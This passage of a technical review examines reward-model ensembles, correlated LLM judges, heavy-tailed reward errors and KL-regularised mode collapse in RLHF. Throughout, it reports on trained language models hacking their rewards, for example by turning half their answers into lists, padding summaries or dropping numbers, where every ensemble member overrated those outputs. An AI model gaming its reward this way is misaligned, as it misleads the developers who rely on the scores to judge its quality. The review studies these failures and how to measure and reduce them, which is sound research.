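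The team then built ensembles of five reward models and measured how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model. With the mean rule and the largest reward models, the win rate was 90% for ensembles with different pre-training seeds, 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% for a single reward model. The worst-case rule did slightly worse than the mean, at 88.3% and 86.8% respectively for the two ensembles. Increasing model size helped about as much as adding models, since five 770-million-parameter models from different pre-training runs reached 85.0%, practically the same as one 3-billion-parameter model.

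Reinforcement learning moved the language models much further from where they started, and over-optimisation appeared. The table shows the larger reward model's average score on the assistant task after PPO training against the smallest reward models, at three strengths of KL penalty.

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
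| Five with different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five with different pre-training seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Different pre-training seeds delayed the decline and made it much smaller. With the two larger reward model sizes, ensembles of this kind showed no decline by this measure.

The larger reward model may be an unreliable measure because it was trained on the same preferences, and an evaluator that shares the reward's errors will score some hacking as improvement. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a general-purpose language model as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking, and win rates fell as the trained models moved further from the starting model.

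### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the outputs of models trained with reward ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds. On the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training, roughly 50% of the outputs were lists. Reddit summaries and the longest passage copied verbatim from the post both doubled in length, although annotators had only slightly favoured longer summaries. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

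The team identified these changes by comparing outputs with the preference data and did not ask people whether the lists were worse. The ensemble averaged its members' scores, and only three of the five members led to so many lists when used alone, so a worst-case rule might have reduced the number of lists. It would have limited length less, because answers also grew substantially longer with the individual members. Lists in half of all answers also look like a loss of variety, though the experiment did not measure diversity.

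Disagreement within the ensemble gave little warning because it is a poor measure of uncertainty far from the training data. Near the boundary between answers that people prefer and answers that they reject, small differences in training change whether a model scores an answer high or low, so disagreement there reflects uncertainty. Far from the data, each model extends the trend it has learned, and the models agree because they have all learned roughly the same trend.

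Suppose five reward models were trained on answers of about 100 words, among which longer ones did slightly better. Each model adds a fixed number of points per extra word, and the five amounts are evenly spaced from 0.009 to 0.011. For a rambling answer of 1,000 words, each model adds between 8.1 and 9.9 points. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, still adds 8.1. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.2 from the mean of 9.

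Coste and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed, probably mainly because their labels came from a different source. They used the same gold model to label the training data and to evaluate the results, so any bias it had towards lists or length would have counted as true quality. They also flipped some labels at random, which did not push the reward models in any consistent direction. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, whose quirks every reward model could learn. They also trained nearly to convergence at each penalty strength, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked reward and distance during a run.

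Pre-training several language models is expensive, which may be why researchers still build ensembles on a single pre-trained one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model and measures uncertainty by the spread of their scores. The scoring networks all receive identical features, so they have even more in common than Gleave and Irving's copies, which fine-tuning at least changed throughout.

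### Rare but enormous errors

How well a combination works also depends on how large the errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty makes this reward safe to optimise. The answer depends on the error's tail, the probability that the error exceeds a large value t. An error is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

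For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is t⁻³ among the starting model's outputs. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. A model that produced such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would gain about 10 points of average reward. The KL distance would be only about

0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.16 nats

Producing errors above a million in one of every 100,000 outputs adds the same 10 points with an even smaller KL divergence, about 0.0003 nats. A large enough error threshold t makes the divergence arbitrarily small, so no KL penalty can rule this out. Average quality hardly changes because almost all the outputs stay the same. With a light tail of e⁻ᵗ, by contrast, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

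Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any heavy-tailed reward, but not that training would find it. Their theorems concern a single reward, but the same reasoning applies when developers combine several.

When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed errors is huge, usually only one of them is huge. For large t, therefore,

P(X₁ + X₂ > t) ≈ P(X₁ > t) + P(X₂ > t)

If two errors both have tails of t⁻³, their sum has a tail of 2t⁻³. If one error is light-tailed, its contribution becomes negligible and the sum keeps the other's heavy tail. A sum is therefore about as vulnerable as its worst component. Averaging five errors with t⁻³ tails makes extreme values 25 times rarer, because one error must now exceed 5t to push the average past t, which has probability 5 × (5t)⁻³ = t⁻³/25. But the tail still shrinks at the same slow rate, so the same exploit works.

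For the minimum to exceed t, every error has to exceed t:

P(min > t) = P(X₁ > t) × P(X₂ > t) × … × P(Xₖ > t)

With five independent errors, the tail is t⁻¹⁵, and the probability of an error above 1,000 drops from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁵. But the KL distance depends on the logarithm of that probability, so producing these outputs 1% of the time still requires a KL distance of only about 1 nat. A tail of t⁻¹⁵ is also still heavy, so a larger t again brings the required KL distance close to zero.

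The minimum gives much better protection when one component is bounded or light-tailed. It can never exceed any of its components, so one such component makes the combination bounded or light-tailed, even if the errors are not independent. But if all the components contain the same heavy-tailed error, the minimum contains it too, and the tail returns to t⁻³.

The minimum is sensitive to the scales of its components. If one component is a pass-or-fail check worth 0 or 1 and the others usually score above 1, the minimum will usually equal the check's score, regardless of the others. Kwa and colleagues add that limiting a reward can create a new error when true quality is heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent with a limited reward would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

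Existing reward models seem to have light tails. For 16,000 outputs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, one reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for token sequences with very high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best sequence it found 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. The tests covered only two reward models and could not include every possible sequence, so later models may differ.

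Light-tailed errors make over-optimisation harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty should make quality rise without limit, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality, so that outputs with very large errors tend to be bad. A set of reward models that all overrate the same kind of bad output would have this problem however light-tailed their errors were.

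### Language models as judges

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models used together as reward judges make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. A model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same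 mistake.

A formula from survey statistics turns correlation into a number of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average is as noisy as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

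If one judge's noise had the same variance as true quality, then under the assumptions of the earlier noise example, 90% of each gain in reward from nine independent judges would be a real gain in quality. If the judges' noise instead had the 0.39 correlation above, the real share would be 69% with nine judges and 72% with an unlimited number.

The panel scored 72.0% on one set of sentence pairs, against 71.8% for its best member, but did worse than that member on two similar tests and on RewardBench. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, although this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable.

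Newer models still have the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, along with Google's Gemini models and smaller open-weight models. The table gives results on 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
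|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six and the five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety comparisons, their correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

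Results from other subjects also suggest that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions across repeated attempts, but the sample was too small for the overlap to be statistically significant.

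A low average correlation doesn't prove that a panel is safe either. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot shared by only some of the judges. They reversed the correct label on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already supported the other answer. With 20% of labels reversed, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but only 79% of the decisions with the most agreement were correct.

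These experiments measured errors on fixed sets of questions, and none involved reinforcement learning against a panel. The correlation could be higher or lower on outputs from a model trained against the panel. The results on lists and length suggest that it would be higher, since training against an ensemble favours whatever all its members overrate.

### Signals from different sources

Supporters of composite rewards can accept all of this and conclude that developers should combine signals of different kinds. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the correlation between a frontier judge's errors and an open-weight judge's errors was only 0.07. The judges' different error rates partly explain this, since they prevented the correlation from being much above 0.5, but 0.07 is far below that limit.

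If two judges each overrate 5% of bad answers, both overrate 2.9% of them at a correlation of 0.56, and 0.6% at a correlation of 0.07. But the less correlated judge also has to be reasonably accurate. Adding the open-weight judges to the six frontier ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok did better.

A rule-based check should differ from a judge even more, because it does not learn from preferences. An authoritative tone may sway a judge but does not affect a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. However, the program will accept a lucky guess, which a judge who reads the working may reject. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar contrast. The reward for summary quality made summaries too long, and the reward for factual consistency made them too short. Combining the two might have cancelled some of the error,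 which five copies of either reward could not have done, but the team did not test the combination.

How much this helps depends on the task. Checks of the final answer do not catch fabricated reasoning, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the judge may also reward such reasoning if it is persuasive. The check must also be able to reject an output outright, which a weighted sum does not guarantee. A poem or personal advice has no final answer to check, and a rule can cover only features that someone thought to specify. A limit on lists would have stopped one of the hacks above, but the developers would have had to notice the hack first.

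## The view that narrowing comes from the training objective

Averaging several rewards, taking the lowest, and adding them with weights all produce a single score for each output. Some researchers trace mode collapse to training that favours high scores so steeply that an answer scoring only slightly below the best can almost disappear from the model's outputs. On this view, adding reward signals changes which answer dominates, but usually doesn't stop one answer from dominating.

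### The optimum of the objective

The usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL distance from the starting model, has an exact solution. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of output y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards. The objective is then

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the only possible change is to move some probability from one output to another. At the optimum no such move helps, which means that the derivative with respect to π(y),

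R(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β

has the same value for every output. Rearranging gives the optimal distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs. Lambert calls this the reward-tilted reference, because it is the starting model with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward.

The objective can also be written as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z does not depend on the trained model, maximising the objective means bringing the model as close as possible to π*. If π* is narrow, a perfectly successful training run will produce a narrow model.

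When R is a weighted sum of rewards, the factor exp(R/β) is the product exp(w₁R₁/β) · exp(w₂R₂/β) · … · exp(wₙRₙ/β). Each reward multiplies the probability by its own factor, so a low score on one can cancel a high score on another.

### Three answers and two rewards

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, each with a starting probability of one third, and β is 0.05. Reward 1 scores A at 1.0, B at 0.8 and C at 0.95. Reward 2 swaps the scores of A and B and also gives C 0.95.

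With reward 1 alone, C scores 0.05 less than A, so at the optimum it is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 times as likely as A. B scores 0.2 less than A and is exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 times as likely. The table gives the optimum for this and other rewards. Its last column is the exponential of the entropy, which equals the Vendi score if the three answers are completely dissimilar.

| Reward | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
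|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 alone | 72% | 1% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Rewards 1 and 2, added | 11% | 11% | 79% | 1.9 |
| Rewards 1 and 2, averaged | 21% | 21% | 58% | 2.7 |
| Lower of rewards 1 and 2 | 5% | 5% | 91% | 1.4 |
| Two copies of reward 1, added | 88% | 0.03% | 12% | 1.4 |

Adding the rewards moves most of the probability to the compromise answer, C, but leaves the spread almost unchanged. Averaging them widens the outputs, because the two rewards disagree about A and B and their preferences partly cancel. Where rewards agree, adding them strengthens the preference, as happens with two copies of reward 1. The lower-score rule, which gave better protection against over-optimisation in several experiments, narrows the outputs as much as adding two copies does. This result depends on the scores chosen here, but it shows that a rule can reduce over-optimisation while worsening mode collapse.

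The sum of k rewards is k times their average, so both rank the answers identically. Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect on π* as dividing β by k, so summing the rewards at a given β is equivalent to averaging them at β/k.

This effect can be large. If the scores of the starting model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the optimum is s²/(2β²) nats from the starting model. With s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is 2 nats. Averaging two uncorrelated components with this spread reduces the distance to 1 nat, adding them raises it to 4, and adding two identical components raises it to 8.

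A researcher who replaces one reward with a sum of two and keeps β fixed also weakens the KL penalty. Any loss of variety could come from that change alone. Comparing the models at the same KL distance is fairer. In the example, the models trained on reward 1 alone and on the sum are both about 0.4 to 0.5 nats from the starting model, and their answers are almost equally varied. When all answers start equally likely, two distributions at the same KL distance have the same entropy, whatever rewards produced them. Real starting models are not uniform, so the relationship is looser for them.

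GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so summing the rewards has the same effect as averaging them. But the division also enlarges any small differences left after two reward components mostly cancel, so it can undo the widening that averaging produced here.

### Equal rewards do not mean equal probabilities

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to explain why common training settings produce narrow models. For any two outputs, Z cancels and leaves

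log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

When two outputs start equally likely, only the reward term matters. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A judge's scores for two good stories could easily differ by 0.1 through noise.

When answers earn equal rewards, as correct answers do under a verifiable reward, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the starting model. Suppose a model uses three correct methods for a problem in 90%, 9% and 1% of its correct solutions. A pass-or-fail reward removes the wrong solutions but leaves the ratio between the methods at 90 to 9 to 1, whatever the value of β.

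Adding a style component to a pass-or-fail check can therefore reduce variety, even if both components are accurate. The check gives all correct answers the same score, but the style component separates them. If one correct answer scores 0.1 higher for style than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.05 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. The composite would produce more variety than the check alone only if the style score happened to favour the rarer answers.

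When outputs differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which is more likely after training. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer with a reward of 0.75 started about 6.7 times as likely as a rarer answer with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.25 / log 6.7, or about 0.13. After training, the common answer was still more likely at β = 0.15, but the rarer one was more likely at β = 0.10. A model gives a mix of such answers only within a limited range of β, and that range would be different for a prompt with different answers.

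### Changing the direction of the penalty

The standard penalty is the reverse KL, which averages log(π/π₀) over the outputs of the trained model π. The forward KL averages log(π₀/π) over the outputs of the starting model π₀. Textbooks often associate reverse KL with concentrating on one peak of a distribution and forward KL with covering all of them, so switching to forward KL is a natural thing to try.

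GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting simple distributions. A single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, so it must either cover one peak or spread across both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so either direction of KL leads to the same target if training succeeds.

A forward penalty on the reward objective does have a different optimum,

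π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example, reward 1 with a forward penalty gives A 70%, C 23% and B 7%. The worst answer keeps more probability than before, but the best one dominates almost as much. Equal rewards still preserve the starting ratios.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite view, attributing the narrowing to reverse KL itself. It argues that training reinforces the first high-reward solution the model finds, and the model then stops exploring others. Its method samples a group of outputs, builds a target in which each output's probability is proportional to its reward, and trains the model to match that target by reducing the squared error.

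The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, while *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a run that may never reach it. The model learns only from outputs it samples during training, so it can miss a good answer that has substantial probability at the optimum. But more exploration would not help where the optimum itself is narrow.

### Raising the reward for rare good answers

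GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives every good output the same optimal probability. Developers choose a threshold for a good score and pick an anchor z, which can be the good output with the highest starting probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every output y above it receives

R(z) + β (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The second term is largest for outputs that the starting model rarely produced, and it exactly cancels their low starting probability in the formula for π*. In the example above, with β = 0.05, the common method keeps a reward of 1, the 9% method gets 1.12 and the 1% method gets 1.22. All three methods then have the same probability at the optimum.

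GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA raised both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. They tested language tasks with and without verifiable rewards, and found that MARA worked with either direction of KL.

MARA adds a term to the reward, so it somewhat weakens the claim that no combination of rewards can prevent collapse. The term measures how familiar an answer was to the starting model, so it can correct that model's bias towards familiar answers, which a second quality score cannot reliably do. Unlike a diversity reward, MARA does not compare outputs with one another.

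MARA also depends heavily on the accuracy of the threshold. Suppose an output that exploits an error in the reward starts a billion times less likely than a good answer and receives the same score. Under the standard objective it stays a billion times less likely, but under MARA the two become equally likely at the optimum. Training might never sample the faulty output, but if it does, the output gets a large bonus for being unusual. This suggests using MARA with reliable checks before trying it with a reward model that is easy to exploit.

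### How common answers pull ahead

The formula for π* describes the end of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how probabilities change along the way. They model the choice between final answers and assume exact updates, with no sampling noise. If answer i has probability pᵢ and advantage aᵢ, then

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

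Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its current probability. A common correct answer therefore becomes more likely relative to a rare correct one, even though both earn the same reward.

For example, suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong answer has 40%. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.4. The common answer gets an update of 0.16 and the rare one 0.08. If we solve the equation forward until the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct ones reach about 88% and 11%, and their ratio rises from 2:1 to about 8:1. The drift then slows, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as wrong answers disappear.

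Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say their equation holds whether or not training includes a KL penalty. That seems too strong, since a KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point. In this example, the optimum with a penalty restores the original ratio of 2 to 1. But a weak penalty could take a long time to restore it, and developers may well stop training before then.

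The proposed fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the multiplication by probability, and the probabilities stop changing when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. The GRPO version uses the share of the sampled group that reached the same answer in place of the probability.

Suppose four of eight outputs reach correct answer X, one reaches correct answer Y and three are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives all five correct outputs the same advantage, +0.77, so X gets four times as much total reinforcement as Y. With scaling, each X output earns 1/0.5 = 2, the Y output earns 1/0.125 = 8 and the wrong ones earn 0. The advantages are then 0 for each X output, +2.45 for the Y output and −0.82 for each wrong one. In practice, Sinha and colleagues set a minimum on the estimated probability to prevent extreme rewards.

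They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark where a language model has to find as many explanations of some evidence as it can. The full set of valid explanations is known, so they could measure what percentage of them each trained model found. FlowRL is another method meant to sample answers according to their reward.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
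| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean and genetic rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These figures are averages over five seeds, and the differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. The causal-graph figure is the best of the 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability that Sinha and colleagues report. With groups of four, the method found 17.6%, barely more than ordinary GRPO, because four outputs give a poor estimate of how common an answer is. With the same minimum probability, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%, so the method is rather sensitive to its settings.

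The method also found more molecules that scored above a threshold. On one drug-design task, it found 7,371 molecules scoring above 0.80, while REINVENT, an established method, found 5,695. Above 0.85, it found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418.

A program can tell whether two answers to any of these tasks are the same, but two stories almost never match word for word. If every output in a group counts as a different answer, all their estimated probabilities are equal, so all their rewards grow by the same factor and GRPO's standardisation removes the change. Using the method for stories would require a rule for grouping similar ones, and the result would depend heavily on that rule.

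Even when answers can be checked, inverse probability scaling preserves variety among the answers but not among the ways of reaching them. In a small grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. Ordinary GRPO collapsed onto the destination with more paths. Inverse probability scaling kept both destinations, but the model still settled on a few paths to each. The method would not preserve different proofs for a mathematics problem with one correct answer.

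Making probabilities proportional to reward also works better with pass-or-fail rewards than with graded ones. If there are 10 good answers worth 1.0 and 1,000 poor ones worth 0.1, the good ones together get only about 9% of the probability. This target is much less sensitive to small reward differences than exp(R/β). That lower sensitivity prevents collapse but can leave too much probability on mediocre answers.

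*MaD-RL* (2026) lets developers specify the target distribution over categories of answer, alongside the reward for the task. In its tests, rewards based on KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the model's answers closer to uneven targets than a reward based on squared distance did. Specifying the target avoids the awkward proportions, but developers have to know the categories and decide how common each should be.

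### Possible answers that almost never appear

A proof by Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) seems to contradict the argument that KL-regularised training can cause collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both models' objectives to keep this contest stable, and argue in an appendix that these terms also prevent mode collapse.

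They derived the same formula for π* and observed that exp(R/β) is always positive. If the starting model gives every output some probability, then so does the optimum. They concluded that the model cannot collapse to a single output or a small set of outputs.

The mathematics is correct, but a non-zero probability guarantees very little variety. In the three-answer example, adding two copies of reward 1 leaves B with a probability of 0.03%, so about 0.5% of 16-answer batches would contain it. At a probability of 10⁻⁴³, B would in practice never appear. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that a very small β concentrates the optimum near the highest-scoring outputs.

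Language models also normally calculate token probabilities with a function that is always positive, so every sequence of tokens remains possible in theory, with or without a KL penalty. Researchers who report mode collapse mean that other good answers rarely appear in a realistic number of samples, and the proof does not rule this out.

### What trained models show

Kirk and colleagues made their early measurements of diversity loss after RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. Outputs for the same prompt became less varied in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences from different outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

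One of their comparisons helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the training. They used the same reward model to select the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. Across prompts, these summaries were at least as varied in both wording and meaning as the supervised model's ordinary ones, while the PPO model's were somewhat less varied. The reward model alone therefore does not explain the loss of variety. But best-of-16 moves only about 1.8 nats from the supervised model, and PPO may have moved further, so the result does not show that PPO narrows outputs more at the same distance.

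Kirk and colleagues also tried β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that higher penalties reduced variety among responses to the same prompt and generally made the summaries worse. The formula implies the opposite effect on variety, since at the optimum a higher β should keep the model closer to where it started and preserve more of its variety. These runs probably ended some way from the optimum.

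One possible reason for such differences is how developers implement the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) analyses two formulas for estimating KL from samples, each placed either in the reward or directly in the training loss. Only one of the four combinations, a simple log ratio placed in the reward, gave updates that matched the stated objective on average. Putting the same log ratio in the loss gave an average update of zero, which amounts to having no penalty, and some of those runs became unstable. The version GRPO usually uses trained stably but did not optimise the stated objective. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO may have applied a forward penalty by accident.

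This probably does not explain Kirk and colleagues' result, because they put the penalty in the reward. But it means that the policy a GRPO run should reach depends on more than β and the reward.

In initial experiments on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on long answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

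According to *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026), recent studies find that training with verifiable rewards on mathematics and other reasoning tasks reliably improves the chance of a correct first attempt, but often without a comparable gain in pass@k. The formula for π* does not fully explain this either. On any single problem, the formula makes every correct answer at least as likely as before, so pass@k should not fall and could rise substantially on hard problems. Real training can miss those gains if it never samples a rare correct answer, or if learning to solve one problem changes the model's behaviour on others.

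The objective also cannot explain why a model lost variety before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the narrowing in Olmo's reasoning version happened during supervised fine-tuning. The formula does predict that a pass-or-fail reward would do little to reverse this narrowing. If supervised fine-tuning makes one correct method 99 times as common as another, a perfectly trained model will still use it 99 times as often.

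## The view that one strong reward is enough

An extra reward component requires labels or rules, computing time, and a weight that somebody has to tune. Sceptics think the same effort usually improves the model more when it goes into a single reward, through a larger reward model, more preference data, or better limits on what training can exploit. They can accept that any single reward signal has errors and still argue that improving it is a more efficient way to get a better model than adding another.

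Some ensemble results support this view. Eisenstein and colleagues found that one large reward model worked about as well as the average of five smaller ones. However, many comparisons between composite and single rewards are hard to interpret because the researchers took less care over the single reward.

### What a fair comparison requires

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the single-reward baseline matters. The researchers used PPO and an ordinary reward model to train a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts. A judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 7.2% of the time when training had no KL penalty, and 40.2% of the time when it had one. A composite reward that reached 30% would look much better than the first baseline but clearly worse than the second. The single reward and the composite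 should therefore get equal tuning budgets to search over the KL penalty, learning rate and stopping point, and the search over the composite's weights should count towards its budget.

Researchers should compare the single-reward and composite-reward models at the same KL distance from the starting model, since summing rewards at a fixed β weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Comparing only the final models can also mislead, because once the single-reward model's quality has passed its peak, any method that slows training will look better at the final step. Plotting quality against KL distance for both runs shows whether the composite ever beats the single reward's best point.

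Equal compute matters in this comparison because an ensemble uses more than a single reward model. In *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), an ensemble of four reward models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, took about four hours to train, against one hour for a single model, and took four times as long to score a batch of answers. A fair single-reward baseline could use that extra compute for a larger model.

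The evaluator should not have supplied any of the training reward, and ideally should not have labelled the preferences or chosen the settings either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used one gold model to label the data, choose each method's settings and score the final results. They then rechecked one group of trained models with a judge from an unrelated family, Google's Gemma 3, and got the same ranking. Fu and Xue's gold model was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models it assessed, so it could easily share their errors. They also used a GPT model as a separate judge, and its verdicts deserve more weight.

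### One reward model, retrained every round

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several ways of using new preference data, three of which combined reward models. In each round of iterated RLHF, the latest language model generates pairs of answers, annotators choose between them, and developers train a new reward model on those choices, then train the language model against it. Each new reward model is therefore trained on the kind of answer that the previous round produced, including any that exploited the old reward.

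The experiment ran for four rounds. In each, the 410-million-parameter language model answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs of answers. The main reward models had 70 million parameters. PPO ran for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty small enough (β = 0.0001) to allow substantial over-optimisation. Most results cover eight random seeds, which is more than usual in this literature.

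By the fourth round there were four sets of comparisons and four reward models. Wolf and colleagues could train the newest reward model on the latest set, on all four sets, or on a mixed sample the size of one set. They could then use the newest reward model alone, average the four models' scores, take the lowest score, or average the models' parameters to make one model.

Averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the newest reward model alone. Averaging the parameters did about as well as averaging the scores. Training one reward model on all the pooled comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats from the starting model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive with all of these methods, as long as each round restarted from the original supervised model.

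The amount of data probably explains most of the advantage of pooling. With the amount held fixed, a mixed sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons, so variety in the data had a small effect. Each member of the ensemble seems to have learned from a single round of about 1,000 comparisons, while the pooled model had about 4,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their setup was different, but four reward models below such a threshold could easily be less useful than one above it.

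This comparison slightly disadvantages ensembles, because three of the four members were trained on answers from earlier language models. Training every member on the pooled data would have been a better test of whether combining rewards helps.

The gap narrowed when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. Every approach improved, but the average-score and lowest-score ensembles improved most and came close to the pooled model by the fourth round. The advantage of pooling may therefore be specific to very small reward models. Both sizes are far smaller than the reward models developers use in practice, so it is difficult to say which approach would perform best at that scale.

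Restarting each round from the supervised model mattered a great deal. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, training over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. A language model that has collapsed to a few kinds of answer seldom samples the better ones that a corrected reward would favour, so in this case a better reward could not repair the over-optimisation.

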